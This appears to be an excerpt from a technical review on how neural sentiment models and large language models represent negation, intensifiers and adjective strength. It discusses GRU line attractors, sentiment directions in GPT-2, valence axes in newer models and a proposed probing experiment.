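A large language model can classify sentiment without fine-tuning if the prompt asks for a label. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applied CheckList-style tests to GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash. Both were 86% to 94% accurate on the original inputs. When the prompt contained no worked examples, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the altered inputs, depending on the skill tested, and Gemini passed 74% to 90%.

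GPT-4o made 8 errors in 50 on its three worst skills, and negation was not one of them. Its pass rate on negation must therefore have been 86% or 88%, and adding several worked examples improved it. With 50 inputs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. A single pass rate also can't give a slope.

Newer models have since replaced both, and there appear to be no comparable figures for 2026 models on negated sentiment, or for any recent model on intensifiers and hedges. Results from other tasks suggest that the problem may persist. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most models were almost perfect on plain prompts but every model was significantly worse on negated ones, even though the models responded internally to the negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found large differences in accuracy on logical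 inference depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expressed the same negation.

Text embeddings represent a whole passage as one vector. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports a large gain on sentiment classification after fine-tuning an embedding model to handle negation and hedging, but it does not show how much of the gain came from negated sentences.

### Prefixes as a sign of negative sentiment

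Prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" and "-less" can negate a word, which linguists call affixal negation. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, asked GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5 to label the sentiment of such words. All three were almost perfect on negative words but did poorly on neutral and positive ones. LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5 labelled too many neutral words as negative, while GPT-4 often labelled positive words as neutral. All these errors are in the negative direction, as they would be if the models scored the affix itself as negative. That score would suit "uninteresting" but not "fearless", where the affix negates something bad.

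The same tendency appeared in whole sentences. On average, the three models classified sentences with affixal negation more accurately when the correct label was negative. When Truong and colleagues replaced words like "uninteresting" with "not interesting", accuracy fell slightly on both of their film-review datasets. They concluded that the affix is a stronger sentiment cue than "not".

High accuracy on "uninteresting" is weak evidence of composition, however, because a model can learn the polarity of a common word without combining "un-" with "interesting". It can't do this with invented words. In a separate task, which asked whether a word contains negation, GPT-4 answered correctly for 89.0% of real words with a negative affix but only 43.4% of invented ones like "dis-roagly". Most of the errors on invented words came from ambiguous affixes such as "a-" and "re-", which might confuse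 people too, so the drop only weakly suggests that GPT-4 relies on knowing the whole word.

### Why overall accuracy is weak evidence of composition

Most sentences in a review can be classified without working out how their words combine. Ribeiro and colleagues found some form of negation in 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences, so a classifier that guessed at random on these and labelled every other sentence correctly would still score 91%. The negated sentences also usually contain other clues to their sentiment. BERT and RoBERTa labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of them correctly, only about one point below their overall accuracy, but failed the simple tests above.

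On the Treebank, the tensor network beat the bigram classifier by only 2.3 points over all test sentences, but when a positive sentence was negated, it switched its label to negative almost four times as often.

Another way to measure the contribution of composition is to shuffle the words of each test review, so that "not" and "bad" no longer stand together. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, did this with a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, trained on Yelp reviews of businesses. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points from 95.84%. Even that drop may overstate what composition adds, because shuffling also puts "not" next to words it never modified. A bag-of-words model, which adds up one fixed score per word and ignores order, reached 93.57% on the intact reviews.

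The difference almost disappears on IMDB film reviews, where the bag-of-words model scored 89.47% and the same type of recurrent network scored 89.63%. A classifier could therefore follow the lexical account exactly and lose very little accuracy on long reviews. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had to examine the Yelp network's internal workings to find out whether it did anything more.

### A running total of sentiment

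Their main network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its memory each word overwrites. It keeps a single vector, the hidden state h, and updates it at every word x:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

The sentiment score is w·h + b, where w is a vector and b is a constant. The vector w plays the same role as the sentiment direction in a language model, except that w is learned from sentiment labels.

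If the network receives no further input, most hidden states drift. Earlier work by the same researchers and others found a line of states that stay almost where they are, called a line attractor, and nearby states drift back to it. Positive words push the state one way along the line and negative words push it the other. The position on the line is therefore a running total of sentiment, and it lasts because the states there are nearly stable. A network with only this line would be purely lexical, meaning it would treat each word the same way regardless of context.

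To study the role of modifiers, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo invented a small language. Its ordinary words had values of −2 ("awful"), −1 ("bad"), 0 ("the"), 1 ("good") or 2 ("awesome"). "Extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. In the notation used earlier, "extremely" has a slope of 2, "not" has a slope of −1 and both have an offset of zero. The researchers generated random sequences of 50 words and trained a GRU to output the correct running total after each word.

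When the state is on the line, "good" moves it one unit in the positive direction, and "not" moves it off the line. From there, "good" moves it one unit in the negative direction and "bad" one unit in the positive direction. "Extremely" moves the state to a different place off the line, where "good" counts for +2 and "bad" for −2. The state stays off the line for one word after "extremely" and four words after "not", exactly as long as each modifier's effect lasts.

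The sideways shift changes how the network processes the next word, rather than adding a fixed amount to the score. When the researchers removed the relevant part of this shift, the modifier's effect on "bad" disappeared.

### Measuring the effect on the next word

Modifiers aren't labeled in real reviews, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo needed a way to detect them. They used the input Jacobian J(h), a table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each entry of the next hidden state. The Jacobian depends on the current state h. Reading word x in state h changes the score by wᵀJ(h)x, to a good approximation.

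They compared the Jacobian at a point h* on the line with the Jacobian at h_mod, the state just after a possible modifier:

ΔJ = J(h_mod) − J(h*)

If ΔJ is close to zero, the word has little or no influence on how the network processes the next one. Most of the 10,000 most common words had little effect, but a few had a large one, including "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious words such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning". "Zero" makes sense because reviews use it in phrases like "zero stars", where the number determines the sentiment of "stars".

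The researchers then calculated what they call a modifier barcode:

barcode(x) = wᵀ ΔJ x

A modifier's effect on a word x is the contribution of x to the score after the modifier, minus its contribution without the modifier. The differences for 100 positive and 100 negative words, plotted side by side, form a recognizable pattern for each modifier.

The barcode is closely related to the modifier slope. If x normally contributes s(x) and a modifier multiplies that by k, the barcode is (k − 1)s(x). In the invented language, "extremely" would have a barcode of +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", while "not" would have −2 and +2. The barcode excludes the modifier's offset, which is the sentiment the modifier itself contributes. On the lexical account, every barcode would be zero.

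The real network's barcode for "the" was close to zero. The barcode for "extremely" was positive for positive words and negative for negative words, so "extremely" strengthened both. The barcode for "not" had the opposite signs. These patterns rule out a fixed score for either modifier, but they do not alone prove that "not" reverses sentiment. An opposite-signed barcode only requires a slope below 1. To reverse a word's sign, the barcode must also be larger in magnitude than the word's original contribution.

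### Two components and a fading effect

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the hidden states that followed all the modifiers, removed any part that lay along the line, and applied principal component analysis to the rest. Two components explained 96.2% of the variance, so the sideways displacements lie almost in a plane. Within that plane, negators fall on one side and intensifiers on the other, so "not" and "extremely" seem to work through the same mechanism in opposite directions.

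To test whether the network needs the modifier components, the researchers removed them (three in this test) from the hidden state at every word. The network still added up the sentiment of single words but no longer responded to modifiers, and its accuracy fell by about as much as it had with shuffled words. Removing three random components made almost no difference. This is stronger evidence than the barcodes alone because it shows that the network uses these components to classify reviews.

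The displacement fades as the network processes more words. It falls to 37% of its original size after an average of 2.6 words along one component and 4.3 along the other. Along the slower component, about half remains after three words and a tenth after ten. "Not" can therefore still affect an adjective a few words later, as in "not a very good film". But this fading only roughly matches which words "not" grammatically applies to. In "not cheap but great", "great" is the third word after "not", so it could be partly negated too unless "cheap" or "but" ends the effect early.

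### A word-counting model with modifiers

If this explanation is right, adding the same mechanism to a bag-of-words model should make it almost as accurate as the GRU. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tried this in stages. In the simplest version, a modifier rescales the scores of the words that follow it, and the rescaling fades with distance. The slope for a word n places after the modifier is

k(n) = 1 + α·exp(−n/τ)

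where α sets the strength of the effect and τ how long it lasts. With made-up values of α = −2 and τ = 4, the slope is −0.56 for the next word, about zero three words later and 0.84 after ten. A positive α gives an intensifier.

A more flexible version learns extra scores for each word that apply only after a modifier, so "not" no longer has to change every word's score by the same proportion. The last version also weights words near the beginning and end of a review differently, because the GRU emphasized both.

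| Model | Accuracy on Yelp | Share of the GRU's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 0% |
| Modifiers rescale existing word scores | 94.76% | 52% |
| Words have extra scores after modifiers | 95.40% | 81% |
| Extra weighting at the beginning and end | 95.63% | 91% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 100% |

Simple rescaling recovers only about half of the gain. Much of the rest comes from letting modifiers affect individual words differently. This fits the human ratings, in which "never" had very different effects on "easy", "good" and "better". But the more flexible version also has many more parameters, so its improvement may not come entirely from better handling of modifiers.

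Two other gated networks responded to modifiers much as the GRU did. A plain recurrent network without gates gave "awesome" and "awful" almost the same scores whatever modifier came before them, yet it was 92.96% accurate on Yelp, less than 3 points below the GRU. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that such networks can process modifiers but are hard to train to do so.

### Learning a separate rule for each modifier

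The GRU learned to handle modifiers without any instructions about them. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistically Regularized LSTM for Sentiment Classification*, instead trained a classifier with explicit constraints on negators and intensifiers. The classifier was an LSTM, another gated recurrent network, and it predicted the probability of each sentiment class at every position in a sentence. They gave each negator and each intensifier its own matrix. A negator's matrix converts the prediction for the neighbouring text into a prediction for the negated text. Training penalized the network when its own prediction at the negator differed too much from the converted one.

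With two classes, the conversion reduces to a familiar form. If x is the probability that a phrase is positive without the negator, the probability with it is

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + kx)))

where the entries of T determine c and k. This is a straight line inside a logistic curve, much like the rule that Dong and colleagues learned. Since x is a probability rather than an unlimited score, the size of k isn't comparable with the slopes given earlier, but its sign has the same meaning.

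When Qian and colleagues plotted phrases with and without negators, the learned curves sloped downwards, and no strongly positive or strongly negative phrase stayed that way after negation. "Not interesting" became negative, while "not so good" and "not too bad" ended near neutral. Phrases that had been neutral, such as "not here", stayed neutral, so these negators did not simply make every phrase more negative.

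The intensifiers also strengthened both negative and positive sentiment. "Most" moved 21 phrases from negative to very negative and 21 from positive to very positive. A fixed score for "most" would have shifted both groups in the same direction.

The special treatment of negators raised accuracy from 74.2% to 78.5% on film-review sentences that contained them. Accuracy on all sentences rose only from 81.2% to 82.1%, because few contained a negator. For intensifiers, the gains were 1.9 points on sentences that contained one and 0.4 points overall.

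### From sentiment labels to language models

The networks of Socher, Qian, Maheswaranathan and their colleagues all learned from sentiment labels. If such a network scores "not bad" as very negative and the label is positive, training changes the weights to reduce the error. Composing the meanings of words helps reduce such errors, and the tensor network and the GRU are good evidence that ordinary training can teach a network to do this. Qian and colleagues' matrices are weaker evidence because their training objective included a rule for each modifier.

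A general language model learns mainly to predict the next word. It may need to understand "not bad" to do that well, but the objective doesn't require it to store the result along one particular direction. Researchers find the sentiment direction after training, often from single adjectives, whereas the GRU's vector w produces the label and so has to reflect negation for the label to be right. GPT-4o's answers don't show whether its sentiment direction reflects negation, because a model can combine "not" and "bad" outside that direction and still give the correct label.

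The GRU's mechanism may not apply to transformers. A recurrent network passes everything it has read through one hidden state, so the shift caused by "not" is already present when the network reads the next word. In a transformer, attention has to carry information from "not" to the adjective. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo left networks with attention to future work.

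## Reading sentiment directions on negated phrases

The simplest way to test whether a sentiment direction responds to negation is to read it at negated words. Tigges and colleagues projected the activations at these words onto the sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and found that almost all of the projections changed sign between the first layer and the tenth. This is probably the most direct evidence so far that a sentiment direction responds to negation. But they compared the same text at two layers, whereas the lexical and compositional accounts differ in what they predict for two phrases at the same layer.

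### The fit on adjectives

The film reviews used to fit the direction contain no negated phrases. According to the word lists in the 2023 version, Tigges and colleagues fitted it on 31 positive and 24 negative adjectives and kept another 30 for testing. Two pairs in the fitting set differ only by a negative prefix ("adequate" and "inadequate", "pleasant" and "unpleasant"), but no adjective follows a separate word such as "not". The fitting procedure therefore could not have selected the direction for its response to "not", so any such response is evidence about the model.

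In the first layer, the direction mostly tracks single words. Tigges and colleagues took tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and divided the range of their sentiment activations into 20 equal bins. They sampled 20 tokens from each bin and asked GPT-4 to label each one as positive, neutral or negative, given about 20 tokens of context. GPT-4 labeled most tokens at one end of the range positive, most at the other end negative, and most in the middle neutral.

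They then used the top and bottom 0.1% of activations to classify tokens as positive or negative. In the 2023 version, accuracy for GPT-2 small ranged from 78% with k-means to 89% with logistic regression. In the 2024 version, it ranged from 80.8% to 90.5%, but the same five figures appear for Pythia-2.8b, probably because of a copying error. Accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 92.9% for Gemma-2B and from 68.1% to 90.7% for StableLM-3B.

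These figures cover only the most extreme 0.2% of tokens, and GPT-4 supplied the reference labels with only a cursory human check. They also cannot show whether context affects the readings, because few sentiment words in ordinary web text follow a negator, so a direction that ignored negation would score almost as well. The examples include "joy" and "misery", "remission" and "migraine", and names such as "Disney" and "Assad", all of which have positive or negative associations even out of context.

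### Three negated words

To see whether later layers do more, Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." They took the k-means direction from the first layer and projected the activations at every token and layer onto it. Using one direction throughout resembles the "logit lens", which reads a model's intermediate layers as if each were the last.

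In the first couple of layers, "fail" and "doubt" had negative activations and "like" had a positive one, as the words would on their own. A few layers later, all three had changed sign. The first reading was of the embeddings, before any attention. The second came after one attention layer, so "never" could have affected "fail", but the activation for "fail" was still negative.

The three sentences formed a single prompt, so the first two could have affected the reading at "like". Tigges and colleagues report in the 2023 version that the pattern was extremely similar when they ran the sentences separately. They also describe a variant ending "I am not uncertain", in which the reading at "uncertain" moved from negative to positive.

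They then built a set of 27 similar examples and compared the activation at the negated word after the first and tenth layers. The 2023 version has results for five ways of finding the direction, and the 2024 version keeps the first three.

| Method | Examples that changed sign | Median flip size |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 96% (26 of 27) | 107% |
| K-means | 96% (26 of 27) | 69% |
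| Logistic regression | 100% (27 of 27) | 86% |
| Difference of means | 89% (24 of 27) | 45% |
| Principal component analysis | 78% (21 of 27) | 44% |

Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if each sign change were a coin toss, 26 or more out of 27 would happen about once in five million attempts. However, the researchers wrote all the examples, and the examples are too alike to count as 27 independent tests. Even if they were independent, 26 out of 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

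Another limitation is that Tigges and colleagues report the negation test only for GPT-2 small, although they repeated several of their other results in Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and StableLM. The only printed example that negates an adjective, as in "not good", is "not uncertain". The others negate verbs with "never" and "don't".

### What "flip size" measures

Neither version gives a formula for flip size. The 2024 caption describes it as the size of the flip relative to the initial sentiment activation, and the 2023 caption as the size of the flip "centered around the mean activation". The table rules out some interpretations of these descriptions.

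The median change of 69% for k-means cannot be the change divided by the starting value, (s₁ − s₁₀)/s₁, where s₁ and s₁₀ are the activations after the first and tenth layers, although that is the most natural reading of "relative to the initial activation". By that measure, an activation that changes sign has changed by more than 100%. With k-means, 96% of the examples changed sign, so the median would have to be above 100%.

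Elsewhere in the paper, Tigges and colleagues use a scale for logit differences on which 100% means a complete reversal. The equivalent formula here would be (s₁ − s₁₀)/2s₁, and any example that changed sign would score above 50%. The k-means row is consistent with this formula, but the difference-of-means row is not. In that row 89% of the examples changed sign, so the median should be above 50%, but it is 45%.

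The remaining simple candidate is −s₁₀/s₁, the final distance past zero divided by the starting distance from zero. Any positive value then means the sign changed, which is consistent with all five rows. If this is the formula, the typical negated word ends up on the opposite side of zero, at 69% of its original distance with k-means and slightly more than its original distance with DAS. This assumes that the researchers used the same zero for the sign changes and the sizes. If they centred only one, the table isn't enough to identify the formula.

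A modifier slope compares a negated word with the same word unnegated, but s₁ comes from the negated word itself, nine layers earlier, so putting a minus sign in front of these numbers does not make them modifier slopes. The two activations may also be on different scales, because the residual stream usually grows with depth as each layer adds to it. The k-means figure would give k = −0.69, which is not far from the rough human value of −0.4, but the two values are not comparable for these reasons.

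The flip sizes in the table may also be sensitive to small changes in direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from logistic regression and difference of means have a cosine similarity of 0.991, an angle of about 8 degrees, but their median flip sizes are 86% and 45%. If the negation test used these first-layer directions, as the three-sentence example did for k-means, that small difference in angle nearly halved the flip size.

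This can happen if the activations have a large component along the tilt. If they all extend 20 units in that direction, a tilt of 8 degrees changes every score by about 2.7. Sentiment activations in this layer run from about −4 to just over 2, so that change would be large. Some of the measured flip therefore probably comes from parts of the activation that have little to do with sentiment. The sign changes are more robust than the sizes, but their number also fell, from 27 examples to 24.

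### Two layers instead of two phrases

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the activation after the tenth layer is the activation after the first plus everything that the layers in between have written along the direction:

s₁₀ = s₁ + (u₂ + u₃ + … + u₁₀)

Here u₂ is the contribution of the second layer, and so on. A sign change means that these contributions add up to a value opposite in sign to s₁ and larger in magnitude. So the later layers reversed the sign at "fail", "doubt" and "like", but it is harder to tell whether they did so because of the negator.

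Scores along a first-layer direction could change in later layers even without negation. GPT-2's task at "fail" is to predict the next word, and late layers may replace information about the current word with information about what is likely to follow.

A drift that shifts every word by the same amount can't explain the three-sentence example, because "fail" and "doubt" went up while "like" went down. A drift that shrinks the scores can't either, because shrinking a score doesn't change its sign. An inversion could explain it, in which positive words generally have negative scores along the first-layer direction by layer 10, and negative words have positive ones. In that case, the score of "fail" would change in the same way in "You always fail" as in "You never fail". Tigges and colleagues don't report this comparison.

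The next table shows how much this missing reading matters. Suppose the reading for a negated positive word changes from +2 in layer 1 to −1.4 in layer 10, and the reading for a negated negative word changes from −2 to +1.4. The slope within layer 10 then depends entirely on the plain words.

| Plain words by layer 10 | Plain positive word | Plain negative word | Slope k in layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
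| Keep their scores | +2 | −2 | −0.7 |
| Grow to five times their scores | +10 | −10 | −0.14 |
| Change sign too | −1.4 | +1.4 | 1 |

The last row shows the lexical account when the axis reverses between the layers. Every word changes sign, even though negation has no effect.

An inversion seems less likely than a response to negation. A word's original score stays in the residual stream unless some layer writes in the opposite direction, and it isn't obvious why the layers would do this so strongly for every plain sentiment word. An inversion is still possible, and other results from the same paper don't settle the question. For example, ablating a single sentiment axis throughout Pythia-2.8b lowered accuracy, but ablation removes the same component whichever way the axis points.

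The results rule out some versions of the lexical account. The sentiment activation in GPT-2 small can't just be the polarity of the current word, carried unchanged from the first layer to the tenth. Unless the axis inverts, a fixed negative score for the negator can't explain the example either, because it would have made the activations on "fail" and "doubt" more negative.

This second conclusion depends mainly on the few words that the researchers printed. Neither version lists the 27 examples or gives the number that began positive. If nearly all were negative words like "fail", a uniform upward shift could produce most of the sign changes in the table. The zero point also matters because a word that starts close to it needs only a small shift to count as a flip.

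Negation probably changes the sentiment activation in GPT-2 small's later layers, and the sentiment direction is probably more lexical in early layers than in later ones. The size of the effect is unknown, and a sign change within a single layer is an inference from other layers.

### Valence axes in newer models

In 2026, researchers found similar directions in much newer models. They usually call them valence, the psychological term for how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Their work is relevant to the negation test mostly because it shows how reliable a direction is across layers and kinds of text.

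Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, built an axis from about 50 short paragraphs for each of eight emotions and a neutral category. Radwan averaged the activations at the last token of each paragraph within each category and took the line along which the nine averages spread most. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this axis separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUC of 0.772, meaning that a random positive sentence had a 77.2% chance of scoring above a random negative one. A classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences reached 0.828. Radwan did not score negated sentences separately, and the overall AUC gives very little information about how the axis scores them.

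One of Radwan's side results looks relevant to the lexical account. An axis built from the nine emotion words alone was at chance on the film reviews (0.50). This is only weak evidence that the sentiment of words and the sentiment of sentences lie along different directions, because axes built from five and ten paragraphs per category reached only 0.563 and 0.612. A small sample seems to give a poor axis whatever kind of text it contains.

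In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) looked for valence in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, following an earlier Anthropic analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the models write nine stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and averaged the activations over each set of stories. The main axis of variation among the 171 averages correlated with human ratings of the emotion words at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. Their main experiments do not compare negated phrases with plain ones.

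They did, however, compare the valence direction in different layers of the same model. In Apertus, with its own stories, no two layers' directions had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.49. In Gemma, with Gemma's stories, even neighbouring layers reached only about 0.55. Some similarities were negative, but this is not evidence of an inversion, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The low values might mean that the directions are partly noise, as van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge for Apertus.

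If GPT-2 small is anything like these models, a first-layer direction may be unreliable in layer 10. The comparison is loose, because both newer models are far larger and instruction-trained, and their results come from averages over whole stories rather than activations at single adjectives. Still, it makes drift a serious objection to the negation test.

The best layer also varies by model. In Apertus, the correlation with human ratings was near zero through the first half of the network and passed 0.60 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, the correlation peaked in the first half and, with one set of stories, had almost vanished by layer 18 of 42. Radwan found the best axis near the middle of most models but close to the end in models trained for step-by-step reasoning. A test of negation at one fixed depth could easily miss the layers where valence is clearest.

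In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) studied a sentence-embedding model, which turns a whole sentence into one vector. They subtracted the average vector of negative sentences from that of positive ones to get a sentiment direction, then scored new sentences by projecting their vectors onto it. The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.64 to 0.70, even when the direction came from Danish and English literature and the test sentences came from Facebook posts. The main experiments in this paper also don't test negation separately.

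In their study, neutral sentences lay to one side of the line between the negative and positive averages, so the sentences together formed a banana-shaped curve. People place many negated phrases near neutral, so negation might move a phrase partly off the sentiment direction as well as along it. If so, a projection near zero would not distinguish a phrase that the model represents as lukewarm from one whose sentiment it has lost.

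Nobody seems to have repeated the negation test in a newer model, or in any model with plain phrases as controls.

### A probe that would separate the accounts

The basic unit should be a set of four sentences with the same frame, such as "The film was also good", "The film was not good", "The film was also bad" and "The film was not bad". The word "also" keeps the adjective at the same position in all four, so that any effect of having one more word before it cancels out. Since "also" might have an effect of its own, the experiment should include several neutral fillers. Reading all four at the same layer gives the slope directly:

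k = [s(not good) − s(not bad)] / [s(also good) − s(also bad)]

This solves the drift problem. Suppose a layer represents a phrase with sentiment m as s = a·m + b, where the scale a and the zero point b may differ from layer to layer. In the formula, b cancels within each bracket and a cancels between the numerator and denominator, even if a is negative and the axis is inverted. The formula fails only where a is close to zero. The plain phrases would no longer separate at such a layer, so the researcher would know not to trust it.

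The four sentences still can't show whether the model tracks what "not" applies to or reverses any sentiment word that follows it. The phrase "not only good" tests this because "good" follows "not", but the phrase doesn't deny that the film is good. If anything, it leads the reader to expect stronger praise.

The table below compares three possible models, using scores of +2 and −2 for the plain words. The first gives "not" a fixed score of −3. The second multiplies the score of any sentiment word near a "not" by −0.5. The third does so only when "not" negates the word.

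| Phrase | Fixed score for "not" | Reversal after any "not" | Reversal only when negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| "bad" | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| "not good" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "not bad" | −5 | +1 | +1 |
| "not only good" | −1 | −1 | +2 or more |
| "not only bad" | −5 | +1 | −2 or less |

"Not only" is a common expression that a model might treat as a special case, so it shouldn't be the only control. Another control is "The film I had not seen before was good", where "not" applies to "seen". "Good" should keep its usual score there too, but a model that responds to any earlier "not" would lower it.

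The test words should exclude those used to fit the direction and include some that rarely follow "not". "Not bad" is a set phrase, and a model could have learned its sentiment as a unit, much as it can learn "uninteresting". "Not dismal" and "not glorious" are harder to memorize. Both adjectives come from the 30 that Tigges and colleagues held back. That list would make a good starting point after removing words with doubtful polarity, such as "modern", "ancient" and "noisy". The set also needs mild and strong words of each polarity so that a shift isn't mistaken for a reversal.

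There is a case for fitting two directions, one on plain adjectives, as in the original work, and one on all four kinds of phrase, labeled by the sentiment of the whole phrase. The slope along the first can be used to answer the question about the sentiment direction. If that slope is near 1 and the second direction classifies negated phrases correctly, the model represents the sentiment of the whole phrase, but not along the word-level direction.

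The second direction has to be tested on held-out words. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 entries, so a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels on a few hundred examples, and perfect accuracy on the phrases used for fitting would not be evidence that the model represents negated sentiment. Perfect accuracy on new words would be strong evidence that the model does more than add a fixed vector for "not", because adding the same vector to "good" and "bad" cannot make a linear classifier reverse both.

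Sentiment also collects at later tokens, so researchers should take readings at the adjective, the next token and the full stop, in every layer. When the adjective comes before a noun, as in "not a good film", they should also check the noun. At each position, it would help to record how far the phrase has moved off the sentiment direction, given the banana shape, and to repeat the measurement along some random directions to see what slopes arise by chance.

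The experiment need not be large. If the slope varies across adjective pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, thirty independent pairs would estimate the average to within about 0.18 either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the human value of roughly −0.4 from zero, and both from 1. The original 27 examples would have been nearly enough if each had come with its plain and opposite versions.

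## Reading intensifiers and hedges in model representations

A model can store the fact that "gorgeous" is stronger than "pretty" using one fixed entry per word, as a dictionary does. It can also compose strength, by making "very pretty" stronger than "pretty" when the two words occur together. There is good evidence that models represent the strength of single words, but the evidence that they compose strength is much weaker. Nobody appears to have measured the modifier slope of "very" or "somewhat" on a language model's sentiment direction.

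### Strong and mild adjectives

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, tested whether BERT's activations reflect the strength of adjectives. They used half-scales, which run from a mild word to an extreme one without crossing to its opposite, such as "good", "great", "wonderful" and "awesome". Some were unrelated to sentiment, such as "damp", "moist" and "wet". For each half-scale, they chose ten sentences and put each of its adjectives into all ten, so the words appeared in identical contexts.

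They then subtracted the activation of the mildest adjective from that of the most extreme one and averaged the result over sentences and scales:

δ = average of [h(extreme) − h(mild)]

The subtraction should remove what the two words share, such as beauty for "gorgeous" and "pretty", and leave the difference in intensity. Adjectives with a higher cosine similarity to δ count as more intense. To keep the test fair, the researchers built δ from one dataset, tested it on another and left out any scale whose mildest or most extreme word appeared in both.

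BERT correctly ordered 64.6% of the adjective pairs in DeMelo (548 pairs), 73.9% in Crowd (330) and 93.4% in Wilkinson (61). DeMelo is the hardest partly because 44% of its scales contain ties, which the method can almost never predict. A δ made from only "awesome" minus "good" did about as well, with 65.3% on DeMelo and 70.9% on Crowd.

However, word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context, scored 63.3%, 65.7% and 80.3%, and its correct results must come from information about individual words. BERT's advantage on Crowd and Wilkinson doesn't show composition either, because the test compares different adjectives in the same sentence, never the same adjective with and without a modifier. BERT's scores also come from its best layer in each test, whereas word2vec has no layers to choose from.

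δ may partly reflect word frequency. Extreme adjectives tend to be rarer than mild ones, and ranking the rarer word as stronger gave 57.5%, 60.6% and 75.4%.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki also used the rankings to interpret indirect answers. If someone asks "Was it a good ad?" and hears "It was a great ad", the answer is yes, because "great" is at least as strong as "good". The best version was right on 74.0% of 123 examples, compared with 69.1% for always answering yes. When the reply contained a negation, their program used a rule to switch the answer, so this result doesn't show how BERT represents "not".

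Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) extended the test to larger models in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*. They read activations directly from BERT and RoBERTa, and tried giving these two models all the adjectives on a scale as one shuffled string, such as "great wonderful good awesome". This unnatural input generally worked better than separate sentences, especially for RoBERTa.

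For the larger models, the researchers relied on outputs. If a model represents "awesome" as stronger than "good", it should assign a higher probability to "good but not awesome" than to "awesome but not good". The researchers tried 34 such templates and reported the best one for each dataset. For GPT-4, they adapted the template that had worked best elsewhere.

| Method | DeMelo | Crowd | Wilkinson |
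|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 57.5% | 60.6% | 75.4% |
| word2vec, difference vector | 63.3% | 65.7% | 80.3% |
| BERT, difference vector | 64.6% | 73.9% | 93.4% |
| Best BERT or RoBERTa result in Lin and colleagues | 69.5% | 75.2% | 96.7% |
| Flan-T5-xl, outputs | 68.4% | 62.1% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4, outputs | 66.6% | 73.9% | 85.2% |

Model size doesn't explain these results well. Falcon, with 7 billion parameters, scored 45.2%, 56.7% and 62.3%, below a version of BERT with 110 million. But the comparison between GPT-4 and BERT isn't fair, because reading activations usually gives higher scores than reading outputs. BERT scored well below GPT-4 when Lin and colleagues tested it through its outputs.

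A model can also represent which word is stronger without using that information as people do. Lin and colleagues asked models whether a speaker who calls a problem "hard" means that it isn't "unsolvable", and compared the answers with those of about 40 people per item. GPT-4 answered no at least 90% of the time. It scored 0.695 on average, where 1 is perfect, slightly below a simple statistical baseline (0.709) and well below the much smaller Flan-T5-xxl (0.816).

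### Why "very" has to push both ways

An intensifier should raise the score of "good" on a sentiment axis and lower the score of "bad". A fixed vector for "very" can't do both because, like a fixed "not", it moves every word the same way. But a model might represent intensity somewhere other than the sentiment axis, and the BERT results suggest that it does. If "awesome" minus "good" pointed only towards positive sentiment, ranking words by δ would place "bad" above "horrible" in intensity and get most negative half-scales backwards. Garí Soler and Apidianaki looked up the DeMelo adjectives in two sentiment lexicons, and 49% of those they found were negative. A purely positive direction should therefore score around 50% on DeMelo or a little less, but δ scored 65.3%.

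Their experiment with five pairs points the same way. Suppose u is an intensity direction, d is the sentiment direction, and

awesome − good = a·u + b·d

horrible − bad = a·u − b·d

Adding the two lines cancels the sentiment and leaves 2a·u, while subtracting them cancels the intensity. The five pairs were "awesome" minus "good", "gorgeous" minus "pretty", "horrible" minus "bad", "hideous" minus "ugly" and "ancient" minus "old". Two pairs are positive and two are negative, so most of the sentiment should cancel. Accuracy hardly changed, at 65.0% on DeMelo and 70.0% on Crowd. So BERT probably has something like an intensity direction for words, though the frequency problem applies to it too.

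A separate intensity direction would make the effect of "very" easy to miss. In the next table, "very" adds 1 along u and nothing along d. The last two columns show the scores for "loved" and "hated" as possible next words if the model scores "loved" as intensity plus sentiment and "hated" as intensity minus sentiment.

| Phrase | Sentiment | Intensity | Score for "loved" | Score for "hated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
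| "very good" | +2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| "good" | +2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| "very bad" | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

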